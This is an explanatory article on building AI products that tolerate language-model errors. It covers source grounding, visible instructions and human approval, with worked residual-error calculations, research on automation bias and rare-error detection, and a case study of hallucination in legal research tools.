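# Designing AI workflows that tolerate model error: source grounding, visible instructions and human approval

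## Building on a model whose errors cannot be inspected

Many organisations build products on a large language model that another company trained and usually keeps updating. This model, called the product's upstream model, generates text piece by piece from patterns in its training data. The organisations send it requests and use the replies in customer letters, medical notes, legal research and computer code. Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, and the organisation building the product cannot repair the model itself. It can, however, arrange the work around the model so that fewer mistakes reach anyone. Builders mostly do this by tying the output to source documents, letting people see the material and instructions behind it, and having a person accept the result before it takes effect.

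Suppose a housing association uses an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants. A tenant asks how long she has to challenge a decision to end her tenancy. The limit is 14 days, but until last year it was 21. The assistant finds both the old and new policies in the association's files and drafts a reply that gives the limit as 21 days but links to the new policy. A housing officer with forty other messages waiting approves it. The tenant sends her challenge on the eighteenth day, the association rejects it as late, and she loses her home without a hearing.

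The association could have stopped this error at several points. Someone could have removed the old policy from the files. The assistant's instructions could have required it to copy any deadline word for word from a current document, though a model does not always follow its instructions. A simple program could have compared every number in the draft with the linked page, found no "21" there, and held the letter back. The officer's screen could have shown the relevant paragraph beside the draft instead of only a link, and the officer could have read that paragraph. The tenant, who had the most to lose, could have followed the link herself, but she had the least reason to doubt the letter. After the harm, a log of past drafts would at least let the association find other tenants who received the wrong date.

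Suppose the draft had given 14 days correctly but left out that the association accepts late challenges from people who were in hospital. The number check passes, and an officer who checks each sentence of the draft against the policy finds nothing false. Most of the measures above do much less against omissions like this.

### Why the builder cannot repair the model

One obstacle to inspecting a model's errors is secrecy. A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and most large suppliers publish neither the weights of their leading models nor the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators, several of which were made stricter,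 but training data remained among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Builders can choose a more open supplier to some extent, since IBM scored 95 and suppliers that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest.

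Open weights do not solve this problem. DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs, yet they scored 32 and 26. A builder who has the weights still cannot find the reason for "21 days" in them. Further training on the association's own policies might make such mistakes rarer, but it is not a reliable way to find and remove a particular fault.

Identical requests can also return different answers, even when builders set the model's "temperature", which governs how much chance enters the choice of each next word, to zero so that it always takes the likeliest word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A supplier's server processes many customers' requests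 together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. A minute difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a summary of the company's work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests to one large open model. Engineers can write the calculations so that batch size makes no difference, but whoever runs the server has to make that change.

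For most products, variation between runs is an annoyance more than a disaster. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points across repeated runs at fixed settings. It notes that at temperature zero the variation occurs in the few items where the model rates two options almost equally. (Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do not accept a temperature of zero.) Small changes in the request seem to matter more. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which used two small and now dated models, exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for the other. With slightly altered inputs, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. Many of those differences will have been in wording only. Still, tenants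 phrase questions differently, so a builder who tries the deadline question once and gets "14 days" has learned little about what the next tenant will receive.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, running each problem five times in identical calls at temperature zero. The models averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 on a consistency index, where 1 means the same final answer all five times, but got only a little over half of the answers right. When they were wrong, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer, while reasoning models tended to vary theirs.

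Finally, the supplier may replace the model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and changes to the supplier's software among the reasons its results might not repeat. Its remedies, which are open to most builders, are to request a fixed version where the supplier offers one, log every call, and repeat the work on a model with open weights. A fixed version only delays the problem, because the builder has to test everything again when the supplier retires it.

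### What each measure is meant to catch

Grounding means giving the model chosen source material and requiring it to base its output on that material. This is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and passes the results to the model. Grounding is aimed at errors that come from the model's own knowledge: facts it never had, facts that have since changed, and inventions. It does not fix a bad search, and it cannot guarantee that the model uses a good passage well. The tenant's letter is a misgrounded answer, meaning that it cites a real source that does not support what it states. Such an answer is in one respect worse than one without a source, because the link looks like proof.

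Giving a model more material can also make it less accurate. Akimitsu gave the models a second version of each problem with an irrelevant passage added, typically 37 words long. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The problems were economics exercises and involved no document search, so how far the result applies to search is a guess. But a model is in a rather similar position when a search returns last year's policy along with this year's.

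Visibility means letting a user or an outsider see the sources, instructions or drafts behind an output. The instructions, or system prompt, are the standing text that a product gives the model before the user's request. Each of these exposes a different fault. A reader who has the source can notice a wrong date. Access to the instructions lets a reader notice the builder's mistakes, such as telling the model to keep every letter under a hundred words, which might well explain why a letter left out an exception. Comparing the draft with the final version shows what the human reviewer changed, if anything. Someone still has to look, and know enough to recognise a fault, before it can be corrected.

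Human approval requires a named person to accept an output or an action before it takes effect. It is the last barrier before harm, meant to catch errors that the other measures miss, especially those that take judgement or local knowledge to recognise. For example, a housing officer who remembers that the limit changed can spot the error without a link to the source. The effectiveness of human approval depends on the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer notices. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs) and approval fatigue (the decline in attention when someone must approve many mostly harmless items) lower this rate. The residual error is the share of outputs still wrong after every check.

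### Three kinds of knowledge about an output

A builder who cannot inspect the model may still know a lot about a given output. It helps to distinguish between why the model produced the output, what the model received and returned, and whether the output is correct.

A reviewer usually cannot find out why a model made an error. A model will nearly always give an explanation when asked, but the explanation is more text from the same source and gives the reviewer little ground for trusting a particular answer. When Akimitsu requested explanations for the unaltered problems, 93% of the responses contained one, but the reasoning matched the worked solution in only 58%. The final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 86% of the responses, but only 62% of the answers were correct, so at least 23 in every 100 responses were coherent and wrong. A reviewer who checks only whether an explanation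 is coherent would accept those. (The grader was itself an AI model; a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.) Requesting explanations was still worthwhile because it raised accuracy by about six points.

A builder can still record what went into the model and what came out. This provides auditability, the ability to reconstruct and examine afterwards how an output came about. For the tenant's letter, a useful record would include the time, the model's name and version, the instructions in force, the passages from the search, the draft, the officer's name and any edits. From this record, the association could see that the model received both policies. It still wouldn't know why the model chose the wrong one, but it would know what to fix.

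Such records have gaps that the builder cannot fill. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) documents 200 calls to each of several commercial models within about three minutes on 1 September 2026. Its log gives the model name requested and the name returned for every service, but lists the settings that control how each word is chosen as "unknown" because the suppliers do not disclose them. One service returned the name "mistral-large-latest", which does not identify a version, so anyone who consults the log later cannot tell from the name whether the model has changed.

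The officer can check whether the output is right without access to the model, by taking a minute to compare it with the policy. The approach is workable because a builder who doesn't know how the model arrived at "21 days" can still catch the error every time, as long as a correct source exists and someone or something makes the comparison. The check is harder when the output calls for judgement, such as whether a letter is too harsh. It is also harder when the possible fault is an omission, because the reviewer must then read the whole source, not just the linked paragraph.

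### The design tradition

Designers were working on this problem well before language models became products. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, cites Donald Norman and Kristina Höök, who both recommended safeguards such as verification steps. It also cites Eric Horvitz, who two decades earlier had proposed principles for weighing the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting automatically against those of waiting for the user. The team collected 168 recommendations, reduced them to 18, and had 49 design practitioners look for applications and violations of them in 20 products.

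Several of the guidelines closely match the workflows discussed here. A product should make clear how often it may be wrong (guideline 2), make its suggestions easy to dismiss and correct (8 and 9), and do less when in doubt (10). Others are hard to follow on a rented model. Under guideline 11, the designer should make clear why the system did what it did, and the paper's example is a navigation app that labels its route "Fastest Route". The builder of a language-model product generally has no such reason to display and shows the sources instead, which don't explain why the model produced its output. Guidelines 14 and 18, on updating cautiously and telling users about changes, depend on the designer deciding on the updates or at least hearing of them.

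The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, appeared in the same month and gives more space to failure. Its pattern *Be accountable for errors* tells teams to plan early for bad predictions, with manual controls and access to a person. The most troublesome errors are those that neither the user nor the system notices, which the chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* calls "background errors". Complaints will not reveal them, so the chapter calls for a dedicated quality assurance process. It also rates the risk as higher when the user is new to the task, distracted or short of time. The error in the tenant's letter went unnoticed in this way until the association turned her down, and the officer was short of time.

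Both sets of advice rest on experience and seem sensible, but the evidence behind them is limited. The Microsoft study tested whether practitioners found the guidelines clear and relevant, not whether products that follow them cause fewer mistakes. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist. An early draft of the 2019 list included falling back to a human where appropriate, but the team found few applications of it in existing products and folded it into guideline 10.

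### How often builders put a person in the path

Human approval still appears to be rare, at least in designs that people share publicly. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 workflows from the template library of n8n, an open-source platform. Users of n8n connect language models to email, databases and other services by linking blocks on a screen. The study traced the connections from each block containing a language model, up to six steps, to any block that acts on the outside world, and recorded what lay between the two.

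| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through logic, parsing or validation blocks only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct, with no control found | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Through a human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| Model's place in the workflow unresolved | 372 | 6.20% |

Excluding workflows with no traceable path to an action, the human share is still only about 4%. The counting rule was generous in that a single approved path put a workflow in the human group, even if other paths bypassed the reviewer. But it counted only explicit approval steps, so a workflow that saves a reply as an email draft for someone to send would not qualify, although a person stays in control.

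Tang and colleagues stress that the figures describe how workflows are designed, not how they operate. The files do not show whether anyone runs a given workflow, how often its approval step is used, or whether reviewers read what they are asked to approve. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, while companies keep many of their working systems private, so a bank's internal process, for example, may look quite different. The 2.78% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of deployed AI systems with human approval.

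The largest group in the table also needs careful interpretation, because a logic block between the model and the action may only sort messages into folders, without testing whether the output is true. One of the more careful designs in the study reads invoices from uploaded files, has a model extract the amounts, repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates, compares the result with a database and sends ambiguous cases to a person. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks mainly catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent entries, and that none fully validates the figures against the original invoice. If the model misreads an amount as another plausible one, the payment record can be wrong without the case looking ambiguous enough to reach the reviewer.

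## How much error a checking step removes

Suppose the housing association's assistant drafts 1,000 letters, and 100 of them contain an error. The officers who approve the letters notice 60 of the faulty ones but repair only 54 properly, so 46 faulty letters still go out. They also introduce errors into nine of the 900 correct letters while trying to fix them. In total, 55 tenants receive a wrong letter, compared with 100 if nobody had checked.

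The same sum works for any checking step. Let e be the share of outputs the model gets wrong, d the detection rate, r the chance that a reviewer who notices an error repairs it correctly, and f the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output. A faulty output gets fixed only if the reviewer both notices and repairs it, which has probability d·r. Outputs that start wrong and stay wrong therefore make up e(1 − d·r) of the total, and outputs that start right and end wrong make up (1 − e)f:

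residual error = e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)f

With e at 10%, d at 60%, r at 90% and f at 1%, this gives the 5.5% above.

The supplier then releases a better model, which is wrong only 2% of the time. The officers now seldom find errors, so they read less closely, and d falls to 30%. In 1,000 letters they repair about five of the 20 faulty ones and spoil about ten of the 980 good ones. The residual error is 2.44%, so the association would send fewer wrong letters without the review.

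| Model's error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Good outputs spoiled (f) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1% | 5.50% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.90% |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 2.44% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.95% |

(Invented figures; r is 90% throughout.)

Review reduces error only when it corrects more errors than it introduces, that is, when e·d·r > (1 − e)f. This holds when the model's error rate, e, is above f/(f + d·r). The break-even error rate is 1.8% for the attentive officers and 3.6% for the inattentive ones. As the second row shows, even the attentive officers remove very little error when the model is wrong only one time in fifty.

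### What the formula leaves open

The share of errors a checking step removes depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate, so helping reviewers fix errors can be worth as much as helping them notice errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the main American food-assistance programme, with an AI flagging doubtful payments and people correcting them, each with 80% success. Lowering either rate to 60% left 17 jurisdictions meeting an error target, and raising either to 100% brought the number to 21. The simulation assumes these rates, so it is not evidence about real reviewers. In the simulation, the AI misses some types of error even when it detects all the others, much as a careful officer can miss omissions.

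The spoiling rate f gets much less attention than d, but at low error rates it determines whether review reduces errors overall. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An objection does not always spoil a correct output, because the reviewer may look again and leave it unchanged. If every such objection led to a wrong change, and reviewers repaired 90% of the errors they caught, review would reduce errors overall only if the model was wrong more than about 20% of the time.

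Reviewers are especially likely to reject some correct outputs. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Only 21% of the workers accepted one correct figure, which they could recognize as correct only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

The formula also counts every error equally, even though a wrong deadline can lead to a tenant losing her home and a mistaken correction to an office's opening hours only means she has to make a phone call. An association might reasonably keep a review that slightly raises the number of errors if it removes the most serious ones.

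### Two reviewers who miss the same things

A second officer catches fewer of the first officer's misses when both find the same faults hard to spot. Suppose each officer misses 40% of faulty letters. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But suppose half the faulty letters contain a glaring error, which any officer misses 10% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one, which any officer misses 70% of the time. Each officer still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 1% of the glaring errors and 49% of the subtle ones, or 25% of all faulty letters.

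For equally skilled reviewers who work separately, the share of faults that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of that rate across faults (here 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25). If both officers miss exactly the same faulty letters, the second catches nothing new and can still spoil good drafts.

The invented split between glaring and subtle errors resembles what Beck and colleagues found. Their workers corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's written rules. Two workers at those rates would both miss about 3% of the digit errors and 48% of the rule errors. The experiment used only ten tables, so each rate depends on very few examples. The paper also cites earlier work in which people who corrected machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people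 who worked from scratch. A draft may therefore mislead both of its reviewers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

Different checkers used together catch more errors than one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, which also add up when checkers' results are pooled.

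### When checking costs more than writing

Let c be the time needed to check a draft, p the share of drafts the reviewer reworks, R the time each rework takes, and U the time needed to do the job without the assistant. The assistant saves time only if c + pR < U. Suppose an officer writes a letter in eight minutes, checks a draft in three, and needs ten minutes to rework a bad one, including finding out what went wrong. If she reworks one draft in ten, the average letter takes four minutes. The assistant stops saving time if she has to rework half the drafts.

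If she also looks for omissions and the check grows to seven minutes, the average letter takes eight minutes again and the assistant no longer saves time. An organisation that bought the assistant to save time will be tempted to encourage the shorter check, which lowers d.

A fuller calculation includes the time lost to errors that escape. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviews a short brief of company figures. A full check takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. That assumes the check removes every error. If it removed only 54%, as the attentive officers' review did, the threshold would be 8.3%. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern that the paper's theory predicts. Its behavior is weak evidence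 of how people would behave.

### How a suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

So far d has been a fixed number. In experiments it depends heavily on what the reviewer sees and when, and automation bias is the best-known reason. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions presumably help, so these drops overstate the harm compared with reading unaided. Still, the drops were large even though the readers were specialists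 doing a familiar kind of task and errors were not rare.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among medical experts, who judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The 38 harmful switches were about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone, so the figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram results. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

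*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, whereas studies of experts doing something like their real work found weak effects or none. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the bias, which may be true of online workers but does not explain the bias found in the radiologists.

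In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Attitude mattered more. People sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Requiring some workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, but did not lower their accuracy (68%, against 66% for the others). Both d and f fell, so measuring only d would have made the extra step look harmful.

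Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to d. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. They were confident but missed defects with no visible signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific work.

### Rare errors

People who search for something rare miss it more often, even with unlimited time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 known mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the scans showed cancer, they missed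 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. The settings also differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew the later session was a study. But they would probably try harder for real patients, so rarity is the likelier cause of the extra misses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a strong shift towards answering "absent" that averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

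The worked example assumed a steeper drop in detection, from 60% to 30%, than in the mammogram study, where it fell from 88% to 70%. Holding f at 1% was also pessimistic, because a reviewer who demands more evidence will usually spoil fewer good outputs. If d and f both fall in the same proportions as in that study, to about 48% and 0.74%, the residual error with the better model is 1.9%. The review then does slightly more good than harm, but hardly enough to justify the officers' time. Neither calculation is conclusive for text, because almost all this research is about finding things in pictures.

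Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Officers who approve letters seldom get this feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. The paper also describes sorting tasks without feedback in which people did the opposite, widening a category as its members became rare. An officer asked to catch letters that are "too harsh" could likewise start objecting to milder and milder ones, which would raise f.

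*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and making them answer more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it raised false alarms too. Planting known cases could also serve as a routine audit, as Evans and colleagues point out. A housing association could slip a few faulty drafts into each week's queue to estimate its own d, as long as it stopped them before they went out.

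### Making people think first

Another approach is to make reviewers think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to replace. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to reveal it.

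When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, while those in the three forced-thinking designs found it 27% of the time. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals. Forced thinking cut the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, and the three designs did about equally well.

But over all the meals, forced thinking brought no gain, with 57% correct against 56%. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points on these averages. Both groups beat the people without AI, who scored 42%. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection. It probably is worth making when someone could lose her home over a deadline. Participants also found the forced-thinking designs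 more complex, which suggests that busy staff might look for ways around them.

### Making the check cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some, the AI also highlighted its supposed path, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

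The highlighted path reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted on large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but had no measurable effect on small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but did not help at any size, because following them took too much effort. When the display changed the path's colour after it crossed a wall, nobody in a small group of 15 accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. Beck and colleagues found no such benefit from money, but only the top tenth of their participants could win anything.

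*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the broader claim that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets her verify the answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people given AI explanations did no better than the better of the human and the AI alone. In three more, people did better, but the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. The five clear gains all came from explanations that Fok and Weld judged to allow verification. They made that judgement after the results were published, so the match may be a little too neat. Their claim fits the maze experiments well, and one of the five clear gains came from answering questions from Wikipedia, which is close to what grounding offers a reader.

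On this view, putting the policy's sentence next to the draft helps the housing officer much more than explaining why a model wrote "21 days", though neither would reveal an omission.

### When the person or the machine does better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

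The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of two tasks from one experiment, where the AI had an error rate of 27% on both. In classifying pictures of birds, people were wrong 19% of the time alone and 10% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were wrong 45% of the time alone and 31% with the AI, so they introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

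Combinations showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to show a gain on creative tasks (+0.19), although with only 34 results the gain could be chance. Approving a letter is closer to a decision, and rewriting it is closer to creation. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the averages come mostly from laboratory tasks with older AI systems. In such tasks the person usually sees the same material as the machine, whereas a housing officer may know things that are in no file.

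Medical trials of language models have so far had similar results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians are also trained to use AI. The physicians in these trials consulted a model rather than approving its drafts.

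If people help most where the model is weakest, one option is to send them only the doubtful outputs. The better model produces 20 faulty letters in 1,000. If a simple program could pick out 100 letters containing half of those faults, one letter in ten in that pile would be wrong, as with the old model, so we assume the officers' detection rate would recover to 60%. They would repair about five letters and spoil about one, leaving a residual error of 1.55%. That is lower than if they reviewed everything or nothing, and they would not have to read the other 900 letters.

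The result depends on how well the program chooses which work people review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

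## Legal research tools that cite their sources

Legal research looks like a good fit for source grounding because courts publish their decisions, lawyers already have to cite them, and readers can use the citations to look them up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market. In late 2023 both began selling AI assistants that answer a lawyer's question in prose, with links to supporting cases. Lawyers who use these answers in court have a professional duty to check them, so the workflow already requires human approval.

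### One question, step by step

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, gave an outdated answer about which test courts apply to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. It gave the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which was whether a law placed an "undue burden" on women seeking an abortion. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and courts now apply rational basis review, under which a law stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. Lexis+ AI linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned but that describes *Casey*.

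LexisNexis publishes few details of its system, so outsiders cannot say which step failed. In a typical RAG system, such an error can arise at several steps.

Before anyone asks a question, the builder splits the documents into passages, because a model cannot take in millions of opinions at once. A passage from the middle of an opinion may lose the date, the name of the court or the fact that it comes from a dissent. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford research tool called STARA that reduces this problem by attaching definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each piece of a statute. The collection can also contain false material. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and he attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling. According to UNC Law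 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text of that invented opinion into their databases, with links, and removed it within a few days.

When the lawyer asks a question, the system searches the passages. A keyword search favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words. A search by meaning turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. The comparison often uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q||p|), which is close to 1 for texts on similar subjects. Neither method checks whether a passage is still good law. A 2015 opinion that applies the undue burden test may match the question as closely as a 2023 opinion that rejects it.

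Superficial similarity can also mislead a search. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, and it returned a real court order. They suspect the search picked the order because it used the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

The system then ranks the results and keeps a few. Thirty years of opinions repeat the *Casey* test, so outdated law could easily fill the list. A builder can filter out overruled cases with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each decision. In this example, the filter would remove *Casey* but leave *Reynolds*. Lexis's citator, Shepard's, showed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds* in the answer.

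Next, the system sends the model its instructions, the question and the chosen passages. If the right passage is missing, the model may refuse to answer or fill the gap from its training data. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may also follow its training data over the passages when that data contains far more text supporting another rule. That is presumably the case for the undue burden standard.

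The model can also misread its sources while writing. It has to work out whether a passage states the court's decision, a party's argument or a rule from an earlier case, and then combine it with other passages. The answer about Judge Wilgarten's opinion also credited Judge Ellis with an order that Judge Brinkema had written.

Finally, the system attaches citations. The model may write a passage's number after each sentence, or a separate program may match finished sentences to passages. Either way, the builder can make sure every link leads to a real document, but can't guarantee that the document supports the sentence.

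A builder who keeps logs can tell some of these faults apart. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test of legal RAG systems, classifies a wrong answer as a retrieval failure when the model kept to the passages it received. It counts a hallucination when the model adds facts not in the passages, even if the answer is right. Better search would help with retrieval failures but do little about a model that ignores the passages it receives.

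### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these products in 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published it in 2025. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Seventy depended on place or time, such as those about overturned cases. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team entered every question by hand and graded the full answers.

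The graders counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any false statement. If an answer was correct, they also checked its citations. For example, the Constitution does protect a right to same-sex marriage, so an answer saying this is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A correct answer without a citation is ungrounded. The study classed ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete, and incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinated.

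| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | under 25% | about 17% | over 60% |

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated more often than the legal tools. Grounding therefore removed some errors, but far from all of them.

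A lawyer who relies on a false answer gets the law wrong, and even a correct answer can be misgrounded, leading her to give a judge a citation that does not support it. To find either fault, she has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, points out that a source can be real and relevant but still fail to support a claim because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, date or stage of proceedings. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen this kind of problem with both Westlaw's and Lexis's AI. The defender explained that a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe the conditions under which a court would accept it and cite a case that contains no such statement.

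### What the vendors disputed

Much of the disagreement is about the word "hallucination". LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and after the test it said that it had never promised perfection, only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Magesh and colleagues reply that, on such a definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be hallucination-free. They have the better of this argument. A link to a real case is worth having, but a lawyer can discover an invented case in seconds, so the vendors' promise covers the error she needs least help with. (Magesh and colleagues also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, a year that had not yet begun.)

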